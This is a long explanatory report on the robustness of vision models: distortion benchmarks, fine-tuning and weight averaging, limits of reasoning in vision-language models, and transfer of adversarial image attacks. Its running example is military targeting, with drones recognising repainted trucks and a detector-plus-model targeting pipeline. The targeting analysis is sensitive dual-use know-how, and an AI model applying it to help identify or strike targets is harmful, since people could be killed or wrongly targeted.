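- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
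- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strips of colour.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** scatters small patches from other pictures over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The test has 16 categories, one of which combines cars and trucks, so guessing would score about 6 per cent. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION's pictures, compared with about 40 for an older test set of blur, noise and fog. Nineteen people took part in a laboratory experiment, viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds before choosing a category. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

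| Who or what classified the pictures | All six distortions | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION by CLIP's method | 57.3 | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 71.0 | 29.1 |
| ViT-B, trained on LAION by CLIP's method | 36.4 | 35.8 | 19.2 |
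| EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet | 33.2 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 20.8 | 7.0 |

Large, broadly trained models can therefore cope with changes that almost certainly appear in no image library. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general vision-language models from 2024, scored above the average person. Broad data alone was not enough. ViT-B learned from LAION and then from a large labelled part of ImageNet, yet it barely beat EfficientNet-B3, a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet. ViT-H learned from the same two sources but has about seven times as many parameters as ViT-B, and it scored 21 points higher. It also divides pictures into finer patches, so size may not explain the whole difference.

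The totals are low partly because the researchers set the highest distortion strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The pictures usually still contained useful information, though. After fine-tuning on distorted training pictures, ViT-H improved from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers.

A model could score highly without recognising the object. The stickers hide between 66 and 92 per cent of it, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background that remains visible. Relying on the background could help a drone find a striped truck on a road, but it could also make the drone flag anything else on the road. The models' errors overlapped only partly with people's (error consistency between about 0.15 and 0.45). LAION-C tests tolerance of strange pictures in general, because none of its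 six distortions changes only an object's paint and leaves the rest of the scene intact.

### What fine-tuning takes away

Adapting a broadly trained model to a narrower collection usually improves its accuracy on that collection. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder unchanged and trained a new last layer on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, to 85.4 per cent, on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-Adversarial.

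Nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared as a result, but its average accuracy on the changed pictures fell only slightly. Most of the drop in effective robustness came from the rise in ordinary accuracy, which raised the score that the line predicts.

Training the whole network can do more damage. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain why with a simple two-layer model in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Suppose an encoder adds two cues, a and b, each with a weight of 1, and the last layer multiplies the sum by v. The correct score is a + b, so v should be 1. In the library, however, b is always zero.

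If only the last layer is trained, v rises from 0 to 1, and the score is also correct for new pictures in which b matters. If both layers are trained together from v = 0, the weight on a rises along with v. Training ends when their product is 1, which with very small steps happens at v ≈ 0.79 and a weight on a of about 1.27. The weight on b is still 1, because b never affects the loss. The final score is therefore

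1.27 × 0.79 × a + 1 × 0.79 × b ≈ a + 0.79b

The model is perfect on the library but now gives b too little weight, and no test on library pictures would reveal this. In this example, developers can avoid the problem by training the last layer first. v then reaches 1 and the loss falls to zero, so a second stage that trains everything leaves the encoder unchanged. In real networks the pretrained features are not perfect, so the second stage still changes them, but less than training everything from the start would.

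Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts, such as from photographs to sketches and from satellite pictures of North America to ones of Africa and Europe:

| Method | Familiar pictures | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Train the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping early did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used the changed pictures to choose when to stop. Full fine-tuning then reached 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 for training only the last layer. They also measured how far the encoder's outputs moved in one data set. Full fine-tuning moved them only about 13 per cent further for familiar pictures than for changed ones, so the direct evidence of uneven distortion is modest. The two-step method moved the outputs for both kinds of picture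 about twenty times less than full fine-tuning did.

Full fine-tuning did better on changed pictures when the original features were poor or the changed pictures closely resembled the training set. It might therefore help a classifier recognize a truck in slightly different light, even if it does not help with a truck in dazzle paint.

### Averaging the old and new parameters

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover much of the loss. They keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and average its parameters with those of the fine-tuned model, one by one:

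new parameters = (1 − α) × original parameters + α × fine-tuned parameters

With α at 0.5, a parameter that moved from 0.20 to 0.30 during fine-tuning becomes 0.25. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their parameters. Averaging two networks trained separately from random parameters usually produces an inaccurate one. The averaged model is the same size as the original, so it runs just as fast.

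*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives figures for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Test pictures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Sketches | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% |
| Renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-Adversarial | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% |

Averaging recovered about four-fifths of the loss on renditions and on ImageNet-Adversarial, and the averaged model did better than the original on sketches. In their own tests on six other shifts, including wildlife cameras at new locations, Wortsman and colleagues gained 2 to 23 points over ordinary fine-tuning. *Model soups* (2022) adapts the idea by averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies averaging to language models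 that solve mathematics problems.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in training settings greatly affect accuracy on changed pictures, and that the best settings cannot be identified from accuracy on the target collection.

### The same problem in newer models

Later work still finds this trade-off. In *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), longer fine-tuning of CLIP kept improving the fit to the training pictures but gradually lowered accuracy on changed ones. One remedy is to fine-tune with CLIP's original loss, writing the labels as phrases. In the comparison from *The Geometry of Robustness*, this reached 71.4 per cent on renditions, better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than averaging. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) extends the method to training against optimised patterns. *Sparse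 Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) proposes another method that changes only the vision encoder and last layer.

Vision-language models that write answers can also lose abilities. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) tracked two InternVL models on 18 benchmarks during fine-tuning. Average performance first improved and then became unstable, which the paper attributes to overfitting. *ViSurf* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on questions about charts and documents when the training set didn't include such questions.

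*Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a narrow image library. It reports on two large models fine-tuned on computer-generated pictures of crops. Gemma 4 31B improved modestly on other generated pictures but not on real ones, and Qwen3.5 27B got worse on both. Both models have tens of billions of parameters, but their size did not prevent the problems of narrow training data.

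A model that seems to have lost knowledge after retraining may sometimes only have changed how it answers. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes models that learned a counting task and then, when asked to describe a picture of boots, answered "There are 2 boots in this image". They still recognised the boots, and training on a third task largely restored normal descriptions. A model fine-tuned on military vehicles might similarly answer "tank" or "truck" too readily even though its encoder still carried the information needed for a better answer. Most of these experiments tested general abilities rather than repainted objects, so they show that the risk exists but not how large it is for striped trucks.

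### Three ways to use a targeting library

What the argument about larger models predicts depends on how the model uses the library.

If the larger model is trained from scratch on the library, the argument's premises hold and imply that it will share the small model's dependence on green paint. Evidence from fixed training sets mostly supports this, although a larger network may read the outline more accurately. But a model trained only on labelled frames of vehicles would never have learned language and could not write out reasoning steps, so the argument, read this way, does not apply to a reasoning model.

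The argument predicts the same failures in a larger model fine-tuned on van Lier and colleagues' library only if fine-tuning erases what earlier training contributed. In the CLIP experiments, fine-tuning caused partial losses that depended heavily on the method. CLIP still labelled about two-thirds of the renditions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and averaging raised that to three-quarters. But ImageNet has 1,000 varied categories, while the library had nine vehicles driving in circles, so fine-tuning on the library could cause much larger losses. A small detector with general pretraining can lose robustness in the same way.

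Instead of retraining the model, a user can include a few library pictures in the prompt with the question. This leaves the parameters unchanged and overwrites nothing the model learned earlier, so the argument about retraining gives no reason to expect the small model's failures. The examples could still mislead the model. If every truck in them is green, it may treat green as part of what the user is looking for.

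The nearest evidence on this last option comes from Radford and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on CLIP's features using 1 to 128 examples per category. With 16 examples, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust on changed pictures, and its robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models shrank with more examples. Fitting a classifier differs from prompting, though, and makes poor use of what the model has already learned. People, by contrast, improved from 54 to 76 per cent at naming cat and dog breeds after seeing one sample picture of each, and a second sample added almost nothing.

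The Two Majors channel's informal trial is closer to prompting than to either kind of training. Nobody had retrained the models on a targeting library, so their success is not evidence that a model fine-tuned on green trucks would do as well.

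## Whether step-by-step reasoning corrects what the model sees

The large models in the Two Majors trial gave their answers as text, and a model that produces text can also write out reasoning steps before it names an object. How much those steps can help depends on how much information from the image reaches the part of the model that generates them.

### From picture to written answer

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder produces one list of numbers for each patch of the picture, which makes 256 lists for a picture 224 pixels on a side with 14-pixel patches. The projector, a small network, converts each list into an image token, which is a list of the length that the language model uses for word fragments. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question, computes a softmax value for every possible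 next word fragment, adds one fragment to its text and repeats.

A reasoning model works the same way but writes many fragments before it answers. Each fragment can depend on everything written so far, so a model that has listed an object's parts can use that list in its next step. In the usual design, though, the encoder runs only once, before the writing begins, and the image tokens stay the same however long the model writes. If E(x) stands for the tokens of picture x and q for the question, then

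probability of an answer = f(E(x), q)

If the encoder produced identical tokens for a striped truck and a striped tent, the language model could not tell them apart, however long it reasoned. Real encoders almost never produce identical tokens for two different pictures, but the difference can be too small for the language model to use.

Zooming in partly overcomes this limit. A model that can crop the picture sends the enlarged crop through the encoder and gets new tokens, which may contain details that the first set lacked. The crop still can't contain more detail than the camera recorded.

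### How reasoning could outweigh the paint

In the two-cue example, a clear outline multiplied the odds of "truck" by 9, and misleading paint multiplied them by 1/49. Suppose a model also checks the wheels, which are right 90 per cent of the time and independent of the other two cues. The odds become

9 × 9 × (1/49) = 81/49 ≈ 1.65

which is a probability of 62 per cent. Suppose the model also learned from text that armies repaint their trucks. It can then treat the paint as uninformative and drop the factor of 1/49, which leaves odds of 81 to 1, or 99 per cent. Training fixes how much weight a plain classifier gives to paint. A reasoning model can change that weight for a single picture, even if it has never processed a picture of a striped truck.

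The calculation only works if the model checks the image for wheels. A model that has already classified the object as a truck may write that it has wheels because trucks have wheels, in which case the extra step adds no evidence. This could happen either because the encoder lost the detail or because the language model did not use it.

### Details that the encoder loses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes an early test of what encoders miss. The researchers compared CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned web pictures, with DINOv2, one trained without text. They chose 150 pairs of pictures that CLIP represented almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 represented quite differently (below 0.6), and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing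 would score 25 per cent.

People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Most of the vision-language models scored below 25 per cent. GPT-4V was one of two that scored higher, but it was more than 50 points behind people. A model scores below chance if it tends to give the same answer for both pictures, as you would expect if the pictures' tokens are nearly the same.

Larger encoders did not solve the problem. The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested ten CLIP-type models with 428 million to 5 billion parameters. More parameters and more training data helped with only two kinds: colour and appearance, and state and condition. The largest model averaged 33.3 per cent, while one with a fifth as many parameters averaged 39.3 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models built on CLIP-type encoders, tended to do badly on the same kinds of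 difference as CLIP, and their results correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

These scores are out of date, since the models date from 2023 or earlier. They also overstate how often such failures occur, because the researchers picked image pairs that CLIP confused. The similarity measure compares a single list of numbers summarizing each picture, whereas a vision-language model usually receives a list for every patch, so some of the detail missing from the summary may still reach it.

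Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured more directly how closely a full model follows its encoder. They compared eleven vision-language models with their own encoders working alone, using the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Error consistency between model and encoder ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, and the full models were slightly to considerably less accurate than their encoders.

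So adding a language model did not fix most of the failures. This supports part of the argument about larger models, but the encoders had hundreds of millions of parameters or more and broad training. A model that shares failures with such an encoder does not necessarily share them with a phone classifier trained on a narrow library.

### Details that reach the language model and go unused

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models on pictures of familiar things with one feature altered, such as dogs with five legs, Adidas logos with four stripes and chessboards with a piece missing. All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures their accuracy averaged 17 per cent, and 2 per cent for animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been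 right for the familiar version.

To find out where the detail gets lost, the researchers examined a small vision-language model called LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has half a billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers at successive points inside it, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. They repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which there is no familiar answer. The table gives the accuracy at each point:

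| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier on the projector's output | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own written answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Most of the information about the legs was still present at the last layer, but the model wrote "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The comparison somewhat favors the simple classifiers, which had trained on 5,598 labelled examples of exactly this distinction. The animal pictures also came from an image generator, so the classifiers may have detected traces of the generator as well as the legs. The model did poorly on the rectangles too, so counting itself was part of the problem.

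A newer test gives higher scores but shows the same pattern. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about them. The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In more than three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models chose the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 per cent, and Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6 per cent.

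The two studies differ on whether larger models rely more on the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave it more often. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, larger models relied on it less in every open family except Gemma 3. The newer test is probably the better guide because it covers more models and uses mostly small counts. However, its main scores come from models with reasoning switched off, and it did not include stronger models such as Claude Opus 5, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

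Neither test is quite like the striped truck, because a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs has still recognised the dog. A bias towards the familiar answer is useful when only the paint changes, because that answer is still correct, but it is dangerous when a small detail, such as a red cross on the side of a truck, should change the answer. Models are especially likely to overlook missing parts. In the *CounterCount* pictures, they gave the usual number 64 to 67 per cent of the time when a part was missing, but only 22 to 36 per cent when there was an extra one.

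### What longer reasoning changed

Vo and colleagues also compared accuracy with the length of the models' reasoning. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with length to about 40 per cent and then fell. Models kept giving the usual number less often as length increased, but those that wrote the most did not reliably find the right one. The researchers call this overthinking. However, they did not assign the lengths at random, and models may write most about the questions they find hardest. That would produce a similar decline even if the extra writing did no harm.

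Reasoning helped most with chess pieces. The three reasoning models in the original group scored 27 to 44 per cent there, while the other two models scored below 10. GPT-5, tested later, reached 85 per cent. A model can describe a chessboard square by square and check the description against the rules of the game. On animals' legs, by contrast, the three reasoning models scored below 1 per cent, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 9.5.

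Reasoning can even hinder correction. The researchers showed two models labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10 to 61 per cent. The reasoning model o4-mini improved only from 0.2 to 8 per cent, and it sometimes rejected the labels on the examples. So a reasoning model may not make good use of a user's warning about repainted trucks.

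Alzahrani and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models and let each write up to 16,384 tokens. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. Adding a two-sentence instruction to count only what was visible, with a warning that some pictures might be altered, raised the average across all sixteen models by 4.3 points. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the groups of models differ, but the instruction took almost no extra computation.

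*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) also reports limited benefits from extra reasoning, on a broader set of 1,505 questions about everyday scenes. *BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that people develop before language. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, against 94.1 for people. The paper attributes the gap to models compressing pictures into language and losing whatever is hard to describe. If that is right, longer written reasoning would not recover the lost detail. The exact contour of a KamAZ cab, for example, is much harder to put into words than stripes are.

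Newer models do better, though. On one part of *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66 per cent, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35 per cent. This comparison does not show whether the gain came from better reasoning or better vision.

### Zooming in

Cropping and enlarging the image should help more than further written reasoning, because the encoder then processes the image again. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background from their altered pictures raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. But giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only from 23 to 25 per cent, because it used them on just 30 per cent of the questions. It was more accurate the longer it worked with the tools.

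In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) supplied the close-ups themselves instead of leaving the choice to the model. Their altered pictures included objects with unusual parts, numbers or markings, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78 per cent on ordinary pictures to 47 per cent on altered ones. Crops and enlarged panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but for several open models they had little effect or made the results worse, even though the relevant detail filled more of the picture. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, so neutral questions might give better results.

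Training on a specific skill can matter more than model size or step-by-step reasoning. Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to count, scored 74 per cent at counting the altered animals' legs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. Its average over all the tasks was only 33 per cent, slightly above GPT-5's 31.

### Asking for shape instead of texture

A user could also tell the model to ignore the paint. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this idea with the images whose shape and texture conflict. When asked neutral multiple-choice questions, most of the vision-language models they tested chose the shape in 53 to 74 per cent of the answers that matched either shape or texture, more often than ResNet-50 but less often than people.

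They then asked the models to identify the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for prompts that shifted the answers further. With the most successful prompts, the share of shape answers from one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49 to 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. Models were easier to push towards texture than towards shape, because neutral questions already gave results close to those of shape prompts. Telling these models to go by shape would therefore probably help them little with a striped truck. Using a 34-billion-parameter language model instead of a 13-billion-parameter one did not make the answers easier to steer.

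A possible explanation is that the models had largely dropped one of the two cues by the time they answered, which left little to weigh. In the models the researchers could inspect, nearly all of the softmax value went to a single option. In one of them, the two highest-ranked options were the shape and the texture in only 18 per cent of cases. These models dated from 2023 and 2024 and answered with a single letter, so the experiment does not show what a current model would do if it first described both cues in writing.

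### Reasoning from degraded road pictures

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, May 2026) tested whether written reasoning protects a driving model when its camera pictures get worse. The study used Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes in pictures from several cameras, writes a short explanation and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean pictures and then with eight kinds of degradation: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, and pictures that were too dark or too bright.

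They also ran the model with its explanations suppressed. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the car really took:

| Pictures | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.01 | 2.31 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 2.34 |
| Heaviest noise | 2.23 | 2.53 |

Over all nine conditions, the error was 11.8 per cent lower when the model wrote an explanation. But explanations reduced the error by 0.30 metres both on clean pictures and under the heaviest noise, and noise raised the error by 0.22 metres with or without an explanation. Writing an explanation seems to have improved planning in general, with little sign that it corrected for the noise. The researchers suppressed the explanations by cutting the model off after one token, which may have worsened the planning of a model that normally writes them, so the true benefit of reasoning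 could be smaller than measured.

Their main finding is that when degradation changed the wording of the explanation at all, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far from the clean-picture path as when the wording stayed the same (21.8 against 4.1 metres on average). These distances seem to combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path into one number. If so, the typical gap at a single point was about 2.7 metres when the wording changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Nearly all the changed explanations named a different action or object. In one case, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" became an instruction to stay in the lane because nothing needed attention.

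A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning sign. An alarm based on it would have caught 65 per cent of the large path changes, with false alarms in 10 per cent of the other cases. But the alarm needs a clean copy of the same picture for comparison, which a car on the road does not have. The wording alone cannot be used as a warning, because the model wrote that the lane was clear just as confidently when the picture was badly degraded. Someone checking such a model's reasoning about a striped truck might likewise read a fluent, confident description of an object that isn't there.

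The study is good evidence that a model's explanation can go wrong along with its perception. It is weak evidence about paint because it covered only natural degradation and included no repainted vehicles.

### A reasoning model behind a detector

Because reasoning is slow, designers often let a fast detector search the video and send only selected pictures to a larger model. The share of trucks that such a system finds is

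share found = share the detector flags × share of those that the larger model accepts

If the detector flags 60 of 100 striped trucks and the larger model accepts 95 per cent of those 60, the system finds 57. A perfect larger model would raise this only to 60, though it could also remove false alarms.

Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, tested a system of this kind on 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6. They used Grounding DINO to detect military tanks. Four vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters then checked the frame that the detector had scored highest in each clip. In 15 clips, the detector had mistaken trucks, excavators and other vehicles for tanks. Both Qwen3-VL models rejected all 15 mistakes, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rejected 14, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rejected 12.

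The researchers chose only clips in which the detector had flagged something, so the test measures how well the second stage removes false alarms. It does not cover cases where the detector returns no box, which is the failure that matters most for a striped truck.

A second experiment separated errors of perception from errors of reasoning. In each of five scenarios, a model wrote reports on pictures of three objects, then used only those reports to choose one object according to a stated goal. Gemma 3 12B chose correctly in one of the five scenarios. When it received reports written by Qwen3-VL-8B instead, it chose correctly in all five. Its reasoning was sound, but its own descriptions were wrong. In a separate test, it had labelled 60 per cent of the intact armoured vehicles as destroyed.

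Gemma 3 4B did worse with accurate reports, choosing correctly in none of the five scenarios, compared with two when it used its own reports. Five scenarios are too few to estimate error rates, but the larger Gemma model's jump from one correct choice to five is hard to explain without a fault in perception, which more reasoning would not have fixed. Size was a poor predictor of performance here, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on every visual task.

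A large model can also do its reasoning in advance by writing the program that a device will run. In the simulations in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), several reasoning models wrote small programs to follow a vehicle already marked in the first camera frame. The programs succeeded far less often when the vehicle's colour contrasted little with its surroundings. The simulations did not test whether the models themselves would have recognised the vehicle, and the small programs may well be more sensitive to colour than the models that wrote them.

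### The time that reasoning takes

The Jetson board ran a small vision-language model at 26 tokens a second. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning would take nearly 12 seconds, during which a drone at 30 kilometres an hour would fly about 96 metres. The full 16,384 tokens that Alzahrani and colleagues allowed would take more than ten minutes.

Larger models need stronger hardware and are still slow. Barkley and colleagues compressed their models to fit a laptop's graphics processor, and the models took 2 to 11 seconds per picture on average. Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre processor. Its plan covers 6.4 seconds, so the car would pass the end of the planned path before the plan was ready.

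These delays also limit how many pictures a device can check. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second would record 160 to 300 more while such a model worked on one. Lowering the detector's threshold so that it misses fewer striped trucks leaves more objects to check. Suppose it then flags 90 of the 100 trucks along with 900 other objects. Qwen3-VL-4B took an average of 5.7 seconds for each check on the laptop, so it would need about 94 minutes to check all 990.

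The delay matters much less for a fixed camera at a gate, where a vehicle can wait ten seconds while a model examines its wheels. A moving drone has time for a sentence or two of reasoning at most, unless it can circle or send the picture elsewhere.

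## Changes designed to deceive, and whether they carry over from small models to large ones

An adversarial example is an input altered with a pattern optimised to make a model err. The attack transfers if the same input also makes a second model err.

If a pattern computed to fool a classifier small enough to run on a phone also reliably fooled a model a thousand times larger, the two models would share a weakness that size does not remove.

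### How tiny changes add up

In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel changes by about one brightness step, which is too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained such errors using a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up and the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

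Suppose a basic classifier of this kind takes the same 150,528 inputs as ResNet-50, scaled from 0 to 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting each input by one step out of 255 in the worst direction changes the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

In the earlier softmax example, where the truck score was 5, lowering that score by 5.9 would change the answer to "bus", which would have a probability of 87 per cent.

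Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half of the shifts raise it and half lower it. If all the weights have the same size, the typical net change is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the change from an attack. For the same reason, training on noisy images protects poorly against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and the networks still misread 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits.

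Generic stripes resemble the noise more than the attack, because nobody chose them to match a network's weights, as an attacker would. Suppose new paint covers a quarter of the picture and moves each value there up or down by 0.5, with no relation to the weights. The typical change in the score is then about 1.0 (√37,632 × 0.01 × 0.5). Anyone would notice this paint, yet it moves the score only a sixth as far as the invisible pattern does. Real stripes could move the score further, because they change whole areas in the same direction and because the network may happen to have learned weights for green or for stripes.

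Real networks behave only roughly like a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption for small changes to a picture and found a good deal of non-linear behaviour even there, with more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The weighted sum still explains why an input with many thousands of numbers is so vulnerable to attack.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

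To explain why a picture altered to fool one model can also fool another, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misread the same altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. A third kind of classifier, which responds only to inputs close to stored examples, agreed with the deep network on 54.3 per cent of their shared errors. Combining twelve networks helped little, since attacks computed against one of them made the group misclassify 87.9 per cent of the digits.

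Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the training pictures. They define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture x into a number f(x), such as the amount of green. With two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1,

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value that y × f(x) can take under the allowed changes

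If a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.3 and the allowed changes can always push it 0.5 in the wrong direction, its robust usefulness is −0.2. A model trained in the ordinary way still relies on the texture, and an attacker can alter it to point to the wrong label. Useful features like this are called non-robust.

To find out whether such features exist in real pictures, the researchers trained new networks only on pictures that look mislabelled, then tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. For example, they altered a picture of a dog just enough for an ordinary network to classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, so all the dogs were labelled "cat".

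| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten categories) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (fewer, broader categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row scored 43.7 per cent, where guessing would give 10. If it had learned from the visible animals in its training pictures, it would have called every dog in the test a cat and scored close to zero. It must have learned from the faint alterations instead, and what it learned must also predict the labels of untouched photographs. Ordinary pictures therefore contain predictive patterns that people do not use.

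Attacks may transfer because networks trained on similar pictures tend to pick up the same faint patterns, so an attack that manipulates those patterns in one network also works on another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. Attacks built against the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

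This explanation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which supports the argument about larger models. Whether green paint counts as a non-robust feature depends on which changes are allowed. Shifting each pixel by a few steps cannot turn a green truck white, so green is robust to a faint overlay. If repainting is also allowed, green becomes non-robust too.

Later papers dispute what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of features that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

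A more important limit on transfer is that some attacks do not use such patterns at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that they exist, and cite a researcher who deliberately built attacks that did not transfer. A new network also could not learn anything about ordinary pictures from those attacks. So an attack that fools one network may not fool another unless it relies on something both have learned.

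### From a small classifier to a multimodal model

Most tests of whether attacks transfer to large models compute the attacks on models that are already fairly large, but Prach (2025), in *Are LMMs Robust to Small Image Perturbations?*, used a small one. He computed attacks against a simple convolutional network that trains in a few minutes, then tested the altered pictures on Phi-4-multimodal, which has a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and a visual part with another 810 million. Both models sorted tiny CIFAR-10 pictures into ten categories. On unaltered pictures, the small network was right 93.3 per cent of the time and Phi-4 86.9 per cent, because Phi-4 had no special training for the task.

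The attacks fooled both models, but Phi-4 withstood larger changes. A change of 0.3, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, pushed the small network's accuracy below chance. The examples Prach shows of Phi-4 failing have changes of up to 2. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.3 is about 1.4 brightness steps per value, and a change of 2 is about 9.

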